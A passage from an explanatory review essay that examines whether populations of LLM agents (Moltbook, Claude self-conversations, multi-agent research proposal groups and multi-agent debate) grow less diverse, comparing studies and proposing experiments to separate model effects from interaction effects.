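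A third test compared up to 20 posts that an agent wrote before commenting on a post with up to 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones, and the results for random posts from the same day were much the same. This counts against a lasting change of subject, but the test would barely detect a single borrowed idea. If one of the 20 later posts used the idea, and its similarity to the source was 0.6 instead of 0.1, the average would rise by only 0.025.

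Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, by contrast, interpret agents' posting as a response to feedback. They found that agents, especially popular ones, tended to write more than half of their posts after their most upvoted one. But an agent's most upvoted post may come early for another reason. As posts multiplied in February, each one got less attention on average, so early posts had a better chance of a high score. A fairer test would take agents that joined on the same day and compare those whose early posts did well with those whose early posts did not.

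Feng and colleagues also found that agents' writing moved away from their profile descriptions. The average similarity between the two fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 over its first seven days. This is a small change, and an agent's writing can move away from its profile without becoming narrower.

### What happens as agents get older

Lai and colleagues merged three collections of Moltbook data into 13.5 million posts and comments, written between 27 January and 15 June. They kept 30,076 of about 182,000 accounts. These were at least 15 days old, had written at least ten texts at fairly regular intervals, and had no more than one gap longer than a week. Most of them didn't last long, and the main estimates of change come from 1,793 agents that the researchers could measure in each of their first four weeks.

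| Measure | Agents | Reddit users | Weekly change, same agent over time | Weekly change, older against younger agents | Agents declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-agent diversity | 0.49 | 0.79 | −0.0130 | −0.0100 | 65% |
| Peer distinctiveness | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.0024 | −0.0016 | 45% |

The table has two columns of weekly change because the effects of age and date are hard to separate. An agent that joined in week 3 is four weeks old in week 7. If its writing narrows, the cause may be its age or a site-wide change, such as a new instruction file. Comparing agents of different ages in the same week removes the effect of site-wide changes, but the older agents may have been different from the start. For within-agent diversity, both comparisons show a clear decline of similar size, so age is the likelier explanation. For peer distinctiveness, the second comparison is uncertain because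 its confidence interval, −0.0034 to 0.0001, includes zero.

The declines are small compared with the gap between agents and people. A decline of 0.013 a week adds up to about 0.04 between an agent's first week and its fourth, while the gap to Reddit users is 0.30. As in the closed conversations studied by Kong and colleagues, the agents were narrow from the start and became slightly narrower. Among the 520 agents that Lai and colleagues could follow for eight weeks, the same-agent decline was 0.0052 a week, also about 0.04 in total. Most of the narrowing may therefore happen in the first month.

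The data are less reliable for the later weeks. The merged collection contains every post that the platform counted up to 8 April but only 59% of those from the following two months, because the last crawl could recover only posts that were still online. After 8 April, diversity rose in every group of agents at once, whatever their age. This rise probably reflects which posts survived more than a change in the agents.

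The shares of declining agents should also be compared with the roughly 50% that random fluctuation would produce. Among the 2,612 agents with at least four measurable weeks, within-agent diversity declined for 65%; the decline was significant for 13%, while 7% had a significant increase. Peer distinctiveness declined for only 45%, and more agents became significantly more distinctive (14%) than significantly less (8%). Before the gap in the data, the share declining was 51%, about what chance would produce. Lai and colleagues also say that convergence is not the majority pattern.

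They also found that 3,818 of the 30,076 agents (12.7%) ranked in the top fifth on both measures, and they describe these agents as sustaining high novelty. But the ranks compare agents only with each other, and in the groups they followed over time, every weekly score for within-agent diversity was below the median for Reddit users. Only 365 of the 3,818 agents had four measurable weeks, so most had little time to show sustained novelty. Of those 365, 294 showed no significant fall in rank on either measure, which is better evidence that some agents stay varied.

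Any convergence among agents hasn't brought their writing closer to human writing. Their texts were on average 0.47 away from the nearest Reddit texts, while Reddit users' texts were 0.43 away from those of other users. The agents' distance from Reddit grew slightly over the months, but equally for old and new agents, and changes on Reddit could have contributed.

### Why the two studies disagree

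Most of the disagreement comes from whether diversity is measured within each agent or across all posts, because a measure across all posts barely changes when agents repeat themselves. Suppose 10,000 agents write ten posts each. Any one post can be paired with 99,999 others, and only nine of those are by the same agent. If every agent started to repeat a single post, so that within-agent diversity fell from 0.5 to 0, the average distance over all pairs would fall by only 0.5 × 9/99,999, or about 0.00005. Individual agents can also narrow their range of subjects without the platform losing any. For example, three agents that all write about memory, markets and poetry might each settle on a different subject.

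The period Li and colleagues studied was too short to show the narrowing, even if they had measured it. At the rate Lai and colleagues found, an agent that joined on the first day would have lost about 0.02 by 8 February, and most agents joined later and would have lost less. The data also stop one day before the flood of token-minting posts on 9 February. Two more days of data would have included those posts and made the platform look much more uniform, for reasons unrelated to how agents change with age.

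New arrivals can keep the platform's average diversity steady while individual agents' posts become less varied, just as the average age in a school stays the same while every pupil gets older. Zerhoudi and colleagues found very high turnover on Moltbook, with 92.7% of agents that had taken at least five actions becoming inactive by the end of the 40-day study window. The agents that left were probably more repetitive than those that stayed. In Lai and colleagues' data, the median first-week diversity was 0.17 for all 30,076 regular agents but 0.52 for the 2,525 that lasted at least four weeks and had an identifiable owner. If many of the short-lived agents were posting the same few templates, their departure would make the platform more varied even as the remaining agents' posts became less so.

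Li and colleagues also removed the most repeated posts, while Lai and colleagues' data still contain identical texts. Brach, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) found in *The Moltbook Files* that about 16% of embeddings were exact duplicates, and Holtz found that agents copied templates word for word instead of adapting them. An agent that switched to a template would count as narrowing in Lai and colleagues' study, but its template posts might be missing from Li and colleagues' data. Nobody has measured how much of the decline comes from such agents.

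The embedding models are a less likely explanation. A third study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), used the same small model as Li and colleagues but covered a much longer period, given inconsistently as 100 days and 18 weeks. It analyzed 377,018 posts from 42 topical communities, excluding m/general. In random samples from all 42, the average similarity between posts fell by 0.003 a week, so this part of the platform became more varied. A longer period alone is therefore not enough to change the February result to one of collapse.

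Posts became significantly more similar in 12 of the 42 individual communities, mostly specialised ones such as one about the digital currency USDC, and significantly less similar in eight, including those for introductions and memory. But *Attraction, Not Adaptation* found no significant convergence among agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks in any of the communities that had become more uniform. The change seems to come mainly from who joins and who leaves. Newcomers' first posts were already closer to the community they chose (average similarity 0.47) than to a random other one (0.34), and agents whose posts fitted their community stayed slightly longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40).

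The newcomers' figure is unsurprising, since an agent that writes about USDC will post in the USDC community. The result for long-term agents is more informative, and it agrees with Lai and colleagues' finding that agents hardly converge with their peers. But it comes from a small minority of agents, so the study could have missed a weak trend. Neither this study nor the February one measured whether each agent's own range shrank, so neither contradicts the finding that it did.

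Li and colleagues could call the content highly diverse because they had no human baseline. Posts on any large forum are dissimilar on average, so judging whether Moltbook's are unusually alike requires a comparison. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) uses the same small embedding model to compare post titles on Moltbook up to 31 July with titles on Reddit from the first half of 2008, when Reddit had just let users create communities. Moltbook's communities were more uniform internally and less different from each other. Reddit in 2008 was largely a site for sharing links, so many of its titles were probably news headlines, which cover a wide range of subjects. Still, Moltbook looks narrower than human discussion across two embedding models and two very different samples of Reddit.

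One later study found the whole feed growing more uniform, but only in its wording. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, sampled up to 750 recent posts about every six hours in April and May. Among the 200 most common words in each sample, usage became more concentrated. Entropy at a fixed sample size fell from 6.30 to 6.14 bits, equivalent to a drop from 79 equally common words to 70. Token-minting commands didn't account for the change. But many of the most common words in any English text are words like "the" and "of", so the fall may reflect a change in style or format more than a narrower range of ideas.

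Together, these studies suggest that each agent's writing becomes somewhat less varied during its first weeks, but that agents converge only weakly with one another, and most may not converge at all. Whether the platform as a whole is becoming more uniform depends on which period and communities are studied and how spam is treated.

### A reanalysis that could settle the rest

Lai and colleagues' archive covers the period of the February study, so one team could apply both approaches to the same posts. To measure the platform, the team could sample one post per agent from the same number of agents each week, so that prolific accounts and growth don't distort the result. It could then compute the average distance using each embedding model, both with and without duplicates and token commands.

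The team could also separate ageing from turnover by repeating the calculation for only the agents active in both of the weeks compared. If the average distance between those agents' posts fell by 0.01 while the platform-wide average rose by 0.01, agents joining and leaving would account for the 0.02 difference.

The main uncertainty about individual agents is whether they run out of things to say or just settle into a routine. An agent's comments respond to posts on many different subjects, so an agent that comments less as it ages could appear to narrow. An agent that goes from visiting several communities to staying in one could also appear to narrow. Measuring posts and comments separately, and only within a single community, would remove both effects. Applying the same restrictions to the Reddit sample would show how much of the 0.30 gap remains.

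## Does the narrowing come from the models or from the interaction?

Agents might write within a narrow range because their models produce only a narrow range of text, whatever the agents read. Or the models might be capable of a wide range that shrinks as agents read one another and settle on the same ideas. In the first case owners need different models, while in the second it may be enough to change what each agent reads.

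If the models cause the narrowing, a single agent's output should narrow as much as a group's, copies of a model should write alike without any contact, and changing which agents read which should make little difference. If interaction causes it, agents that never read each other's output should together produce a wider range of content than agents that do, and keeping agents apart should restore variety.

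The evidence so far is split. In Kong and colleagues' closed conversations, a lone agent levelled off much like a group, and combining three models didn't help. But agents discussing news reports converged when they pooled their writing and diverged when they passed it from one agent to the next.

An agent running alone still reads its own earlier text. To remove that feedback too, researchers have to request each answer separately and show the model only the question.

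### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied feedback in chains of 50 steps, with each agent working from the previous agent's output. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old. The chains started from 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Every agent in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers ran five chains for every combination of text, task and model, and automatically scored each output for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

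One starting text was an angry message to a former friend who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was still a message ending a friendship. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it had become an essay on empathy and authentic connection, and after 50 continuations, it had become a farewell to a friend who had died.

To describe such movements, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores at the two ends of the chains:

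final score = a + b × starting score

If each new chain started from the previous chain's final text, the same line would predict where each one ended. When b lies between −1 and 1, these predictions approach a ÷ (1 − b), which is the attractor's position. Each chain multiplies the remaining distance to that position by b, so the researchers define the attractor's strength as 1 − b. Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor then lies at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.3 after one chain, 0.46 after two and 0.492 after three.

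Strength measures how completely a chain loses its starting value, not how similar the final values are. If every chain ended at a random score, the starting score would not predict the final one, so b would be about 0 and the strength about 1. With both Llama models, positivity scores split into two peaks, and a single line could place the attractor between them, where few texts ended up. Toxicity is a clearer case of narrowing because its scores gathered in a narrow peak near zero.

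Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing the weakest, with strengths differing by 0.22 to 0.42. The design of the continuation task helps explain this, since each agent passes on only its own new text and the original drops out after one step. But Perez and colleagues also varied a single instruction for Llama 3 8B, from making "very minor" changes to "radical" ones. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors for every property except length. This may help explain why agents with no assigned task, like those in Kong and colleagues' main experiment, settle so readily.

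A chain of identical models without memory amounts to one model processing its own output 50 times, so the main experiment tests the effect of feedback, not of a different partner. Feedback clearly mattered, because scores after many steps were usually distributed differently from scores after one. The choice of model also mattered. Attractors for positivity differed between models, and fine-tuning moved the attractors for length and difficulty. In chains that combined Llama 3 8B with Mistral 7B, the attractor often lay between the two models' own attractors.

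### Two copies of Claude

In May 2025, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Anthropic had connected two instances of the model and given them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". According to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, the instances turned to consciousness and related philosophical questions in 90% to 100% of interactions. In the magazine Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran the conversations said that basically all of them went from consciousness to spirals of gratitude and then to something like spiritual bliss.

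Giving the models specific tasks or roles reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. They still reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of these tests, according to a passage from the report that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the drift as a tiny bias that accumulates. Anthropic trained Claude to be compassionate and curious, which gives it a slight preference for related subjects, and each reply strengthens the preference already present in the conversation. If every turn moved a conversation 5% of the remaining distance towards a theme, a single reply would hardly reveal the bias, but 30 turns would cover 79% of the distance. On this account, feedback determines how far the conversation moves in a direction set by the model.

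Conversations between later models no longer end in bliss, but they still often end in repetition. Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on that report, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of conversations, while models from version 4.5 onwards never did. Instead, 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's dwindled to exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with both instances repeatedly discussing why they couldn't stop.

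According to the notes, consciousness was the main topic in about 35% of Opus 4's conversations, far below the 90% to 100% reported in 2025. The figures may be compatible, because the prompts differed and a conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it.

The set-up was the same for every model in 2026, so the different endings must come from the models. The experiment can't show whether a partner matters, because both speakers were always copies of one model. Adding a single instance that continues its own text for 30 turns would help, as would pairing a Claude instance with another company's model.

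### Similar answers without any contact

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested models without partners or feedback. They put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users to more than 70 models and collected 50 separate answers per question from each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

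Those similarities are less striking given that answers to the same question share its topic and format even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same question. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two companies' models therefore doesn't show that they had the same idea. But same-question pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains.

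The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described the answers from 25 models as two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label the comparisons in them. A river appeared in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. In a set of answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues shared, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The river was therefore even more dominant than Jiang and colleagues had described, and the answers did not fall into two main groups.

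The models had no contact, so interaction can't explain why nearly all of them described time as a river. Shared training data might explain it, and so might the fact that the image is a very old human cliché. Neither study collected metaphors from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, and time was among the least varied. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so a model's default answers understate its range.

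Some evidence suggests that models vary less than people do. Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026). Fewer than half assessed how much behaviour varied, but most of those that did found less variation than among people. In one number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

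### Research proposals from groups of agents

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that interaction causes the narrowing, in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They collected over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in AI. In most sessions, three agents running DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for several rounds and then produced one proposal. Each main setting had 50 sessions per topic. They measured variety with the Vendi Score, which agreed with the majority of five doctoral students in 87% of comparisons.

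They attribute the loss of diversity to the structure of the interaction, not to any inherent shortcoming of the models. Their explanation is "structural coupling", meaning that agents that coordinate closely pull one another onto the same path.

The scores compare proposals from separate sessions, whose agents never read each other's work. If those proposals are alike, the similarity must come from the model, prompts and topic the sessions share. The structure of a discussion can still matter, by determining how far it moves from the idea the model tends to propose first. Within a session, ideas grew further apart over the rounds instead of narrowing.

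The first set of experiments varied the agents' roles. The table gives the Vendi Score for all topics together, the average Vendi Score within a topic, and two ratings out of 10 by DeepSeek-V3.

| Roles | All topics | Within a topic | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| Leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
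| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses diversity, but the table only partly supports this. The students were more varied than the experts on both measures. But the experts had no designated leader, and the groups that did have one ranked second in diversity when all topics were combined.

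The two figures for senior researchers come from different parts of the paper. The first, 3.09, is from a test of temperature settings. The second, 1.66, is implied by a comparison in which mixed-model groups score 3.40 and lead the senior researchers by 1.74. Within a topic, the senior researchers' groups are the most varied of the five if the first figure is used and the least varied if the second is used.

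The temperature test is the best evidence that a leader reduces a group's diversity. At all three temperatures, senior researchers without a leader scored 0.60 to 0.81 higher than groups with one. Two of the temperatures used new runs, in which the leaderless groups scored 3.39 and 3.45, so 3.09 is the more plausible of the two disputed figures. In leaderless groups, calling agents junior instead of senior lowered diversity only slightly, from 3.02 to 2.89, so seniority alone doesn't seem to cause the narrowing.

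Transcripts suggest that a leader narrows the ideas by setting themes that the collaborators then follow. In one session on neuroscience, the leader assigned one collaborator brain imaging and the other its limits and ethics. Both stayed within their assignments, and the final title recombined the leader's opening themes. Collaborators began with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of leader-led sessions, and with open disagreement in under 1%. But the students also wrote more per session, 1,203 words on average compared with the collaborators' 337, so they had more chances to move on from their first idea.

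The experts' proposals were the least varied but received the highest novelty ratings (8.02, against 6.48 for the students' proposals). A proposal can seem original on its own even if other sessions keep producing similar ones.

Larger groups did not produce a narrower range of proposals. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the average score within a topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32, with increases in 17 of the 20 topics. Chen and colleagues emphasise instead that the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but that fall comes from dividing a nearly constant score by seven instead of three. Each session produces one proposal regardless of group size, so every score describes 50 proposals, and there is no reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

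### Who reads whom

Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of organising the discussion. In the standard format, agents took turns. The Nominal Group Technique began with a round in which agents wrote without seeing each other's text. In a third format, every agent saw the whole conversation throughout. The scores below are averages within a topic.

| Model and roles | Standard | Blind first round | Full visibility |
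|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.09 or 1.66 | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, students | 2.76 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1, experts from different fields | 1.66 | 2.53 | 2.82 |

If the narrowing came from agents reading one another's writing, a blind first round should have produced more variety than full visibility. Instead, it reduced variety in all 20 topics for the senior researchers and made no significant difference for the students. GPT-5.1's groups were also more varied with full visibility. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that blind writing consistently preserves diversity and dense communication destroys it. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of blind writing, because the blind format also kept a leader out of the middle rounds and brought that agent back near the end.

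Splitting agents into random subgroups in each round produced more criticism later in the discussion and a temporary rise in diversity. With OpenAI's o1-mini, however, subgroups lowered diversity, although the roles in that comparison weren't fully controlled.

The format still had a large effect, though not the predicted one. GPT-5.1's score was 70% higher with full visibility than in the standard format. Within the standard format, changing its agents from experts to students raised the score from 1.66 to 2.87. The same model's output can therefore be much more or less varied depending on the set-up, which supports Chen and colleagues' emphasis on structure. But a role is also part of each agent's prompt, so it could change what an agent writes even without a discussion. Giving the same role prompts to agents working alone would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the interaction.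 The paper includes single-model proposals, but none of its tables compares a lone agent with a group.

Variety also depended on the model. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 was 46% less varied than DeepSeek-V3 when both played experts in the standard format. That calculation uses 3.09 for DeepSeek-V3, but the paper elsewhere gives 2.20 for the same roles and format. Using 2.20 would reduce the gap to about 24%. When both models played students, their variety didn't differ significantly.

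Groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 provide the strongest evidence against the claim that structure is mainly responsible for the narrowing. In a small test on five topics, mixing the models raised the experts' Vendi Score by 34% but lowered the students' by 4%. The researchers infer that mixing helps only where the structure has suppressed diversity. However, the mixed groups had 25 sessions per topic and the single-model groups had 50. The Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of texts, so this test may understate the effect of mixing. In a second test, with 50 sessions on each of the 20 topics, mixed groups of students scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 topics.

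Mixing therefore helped even in the structure that already had the most variety. This may be because the models produce different ideas from one another, or because GPT-4o or Claude alone produces more varied ideas than DeepSeek-V3. Results from all-GPT-4o and all-Claude groups would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Partners that represent language differently

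If shared habits are the problem, the similarity of the models in a group should matter. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, using 23 open models in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with a copy of itself.

The researchers measured similarity inside the models, before any conversation. They gave each model the same texts, such as 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each passage. They then used centered kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how well two models agree on which passages are close together in their internal spaces, and averaged the scores over all pairs of layers. The averages ranged from 0.92, for Phi-4 paired with itself, to 0.106, for two models from Google's Gemma family, so models from one developer can differ greatly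 by this measure.

In each creative task, both models listed ideas, read the combined list and then wrote a final text. The tasks included a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, and a short story about a girl and her dog. A classifier grouped ten outputs by content, and each group counted as one distinct output. More similar pairs of models produced fewer distinct outputs in all four tasks. The effect was largest for haiku, where moving from 0 to 1 on the similarity scale would mean about 3.4 fewer distinct outputs out of ten. Similarity had no significant effect on output quality, as judged by another model.

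A second measure compared what a model wrote after reading the combined ideas with what it wrote from its own ideas alone:

shared information = surprise of the joint text − surprise of the joint text given the solo text

Surprise measures how improbable the words are under a reference model. If knowing the solo text makes the joint text much less surprising, the partner changed little. Potter and colleagues found more shared information between the solo and joint texts when the partners were similar. This suggests that a dissimilar partner changes what a model writes, though incoherent text would also score as a large change.

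The link between similarity and distinct outputs remained after the researchers controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to one family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. A separate analysis ruled out differences in general ability as the explanation. The link was strongest for the early layers, which suggests that basic associations between words matter more than later processing. Similar pairs were better at cooperating, for example at guessing each other's secret words from one-word hints, so choosing dissimilar partners has a drawback.

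This supports a combined explanation, in which exchange adds variety if the partners bring different material and adds little if they don't. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Kong and colleagues' test, where mixing models failed, since that test tried only one combination of models in a few long conversations. Potter and colleagues studied a single exchange of ideas between two models, and a pair whose output is more varied after one exchange might still become repetitive after a thousand.

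### Separating the causes

Studies suggesting that the models cause the narrowing can't be compared directly with those suggesting that interaction does, because their tasks and measures differ. The *Artificial Hivemind* answers are separate responses to a single question, the Claude conversations run for 30 turns without a task, and the research proposals are summaries of short discussions. One measure counts common metaphors, another classifies endings, and a third compares the products of separate sessions.

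The evidence that models already have a narrow default range is the strongest, because it comes from answers they wrote without contact with other agents. Feedback can then greatly amplify small preferences. The effect of interacting with partners is the least certain, since none of these studies compares connected agents with isolated ones that read and write the same amount.

An experiment could do this by giving every condition the same budget, say 60,000 tokens of output.

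| Condition | How the tokens are written | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | 300 answers of 200 tokens | Only the task |
| One agent | 60,000 tokens in one run | Its own earlier text |
| Isolated agents | Three agents, 20,000 tokens each | Their own earlier text |
| Recorded partners | Three agents, 20,000 tokens each | Their own text and two recordings from isolated runs |
| Connected agents | Three agents, 20,000 tokens each | Their own text and each other's |

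The recordings control for how much text agents read. Connected agents read about three times as much as isolated ones, and the extra text could affect them even if nobody responds to what they write. An agent with recorded partners reads as much as a connected agent, but its partners cannot react to it. Every agent would need the same context limit.

The researchers would run the last three conditions once with three copies of a model and once with three different models. They would also run the first two conditions with each of those models separately. The isolated agents would show how much variety comes from using different models, before the agents read each other's output.

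Suppose three copies of one model have a Vendi Score of 8 in isolation and 5 when connected, while three different models score 11 in isolation and 10 when connected. Connecting the agents then lowers the score by 3 among copies but only 1 among different models, so interaction reduces diversity mainly when agents share a model. If the copies instead scored 5 and the different models 10, whether or not they were connected, the choice of models would explain the whole difference. If fresh answers scored far higher than isolated copies, and connecting the copies changed nothing, the cause would be feedback from an agent's own text.

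Each score should come from the same number of equally long passages. The researchers should measure variety both within and between runs, because a group can explore widely and still reach the same conclusion every time. They should repeat the experiment with free conversation and with research proposals, using perhaps 20 runs per condition. People who don't know which condition produced each text should check that the most varied texts still make sense.

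## Does debate add knowledge or only agreement?

It's hard to tell whether agents gain or lose anything by converging on one research proposal, because proposals have no answer key. When agents answer test questions instead, researchers can check whether the answers become more accurate as they become more alike. Most experiments of this kind use multi-agent debate.

### How a debate works

Debating agents first answer a question alone, then read one another's answers and revise their own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) prompts agents to use the others' opinions "carefully as additional advice". After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's.

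Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this procedure in 2023, hoping that agents would correct one another's errors of fact and reasoning. In the same year, Tian Liang and colleagues addressed a related problem, a model's tendency to stick to its own answer when asked to reconsider it. They had two agents argue opposite sides in front of a third that acted as judge. Tillmann (2025) reviewed papers up to February 2025 in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* and was still optimistic, concluding that groups often outperform single agents, mainly because agents bring different perspectives and give each other feedback.

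But a group also produces several answers, and a vote among them can beat a single answer even without discussion. To separate the effect of discussion from that of voting, Choi and colleagues compared debate with an immediate vote on the agents' first answers.

### Why exchange alone may not help

They also modelled debate mathematically. Each agent has a positive number for every possible answer, and the larger the number, the more likely the agent is to give that answer. The probability is the answer's number divided by A, the sum of all the agent's numbers. After each round, the agent adds to each number the count of agents that gave that answer. If c of n agents were right, an agent's probability p of being right becomes

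new p = (A × p + c) ÷ (A + n)

When all agents have the same p, the expected value of c is n × p, so

expected new p = (A × p + n × p) ÷ (A + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity like p a martingale, because its expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can move the agents towards the right answer or away from it, but on average these movements cancel out.

Suppose five agents independently choose between two answers, and each is right with probability 0.6. A majority vote is right if at least three of them are:

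10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Under the theorem, debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy at 0.6. If the agents start with the numbers 3 and 2, their accuracy rises to 0.8 when all five first answers are right and falls to 0.4 when only one is. The average over all possible first rounds is 0.6. A vote after this round would be right 66.7% of the time, slightly less often than a vote on the first answers, because a bad first round lowers all five agents' accuracy at once.

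Voting doesn't add knowledge either, because it only amplifies the agents' existing leaning. If five agents were each right with probability 0.4, independently of one another, their majority would be right only 31.7% of the time. Any gain from voting also depends on the agents making independent errors. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right scores 60% no matter how many copies vote.

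### What the benchmarks show

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5 7B and five of Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Immediate vote | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds, every agent sees all answers | 73.8 | 69.3 |
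| Five rounds, every agent sees all answers | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Two rounds, a central agent combines the answers | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The immediate vote had the highest average with both models. Contrary to the paper's summary, debate didn't consistently beat a single agent, and with Qwen most versions of it did worse.

With Qwen, however, voting leads overall only because of the two maths benchmarks. On the other five, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. With Llama, voting kept its lead on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%. The advantage of voting is therefore clear in maths but small and inconsistent elsewhere.

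The maths results also don't fit the theorem well, since it predicts no change in accuracy on average and debate seems to have made the agents less accurate. A single Qwen agent answered 81.4% of the arithmetic questions correctly, but the five agents averaged 54.0% in the first round of debate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' accuracy as essentially flat, but their series begins with round 1, after these drops.

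Some of debate's early success may have been an artefact of how researchers extracted the answers. On GSM8K, Choi and colleagues first extracted answers with the program from Du's study, which misses some correct answers because of their format, and debate beat voting 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting won 94.0% to 88.7%.

Another experiment froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, which requires knowing the solution in advance. Five rounds of debate then reached 82.9% with Qwen, six points more than an immediate vote. Correct answers evidently come up during debates, but agents often abandon them. In a version that needs no answer key, agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority. This raised the five-round average to 75.2%, still below the immediate vote.

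### Conditions under which debate could win

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different model. They assume that each task has one true interpretation, which they call a concept, and that agents who adopt it are more likely to answer correctly. An agent's belief in a concept is proportional to

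prior belief × probability of the task under the concept × probability of each answer under the concept

with the probabilities of all the agents' answers multiplied together. Hu and colleagues also assume a correct "seed", meaning at least one first answer that is more probable under the true concept than under any other. They conclude that debate is then more accurate than voting.

A single seed may not be enough, though. Suppose an agent considers two concepts equally likely before reading five answers. One answer is three times as probable under the true concept, and each of the other four is twice as probable under the false one. The odds of the true concept become 3 × (1/2)⁴, or 3 to 16, so the agent's belief in it falls from 50% to 16%.

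The formula also treats the answers as independent once the concept is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if agents copy one another or share strong biases. Agents that have read each other's answers may well copy them, and agents running the same model share all its biases.

Hu and colleagues used seven copies of a model and up to ten rounds of debate. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate beat voting in 15, lost in six and tied in one, but its average advantage was only 0.3 percentage points. It did best with Gemini 2.0 Flash, winning on all six benchmarks by an average of 2.1 points, and worst with Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench, where it lost by 7.8. In the debates they examined most closely, usually either all seven agents were right by the second round or none were.

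*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two theories are compatible. Identical agents that count each other's answers gain nothing on average, but a group can gain if one answer carries much more information than the rest. In the paper's method, a lead agent therefore answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only when its word probabilities suggest low confidence. The paper reports accuracy comparable to a full group's, with about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent produces. However, unequal influence can also make a group worse if the influential agent is wrong. The paper's proof of improvement assumes that consulting peers does no harm when none of them has the right answer.

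### Varied first answers and stated confidence

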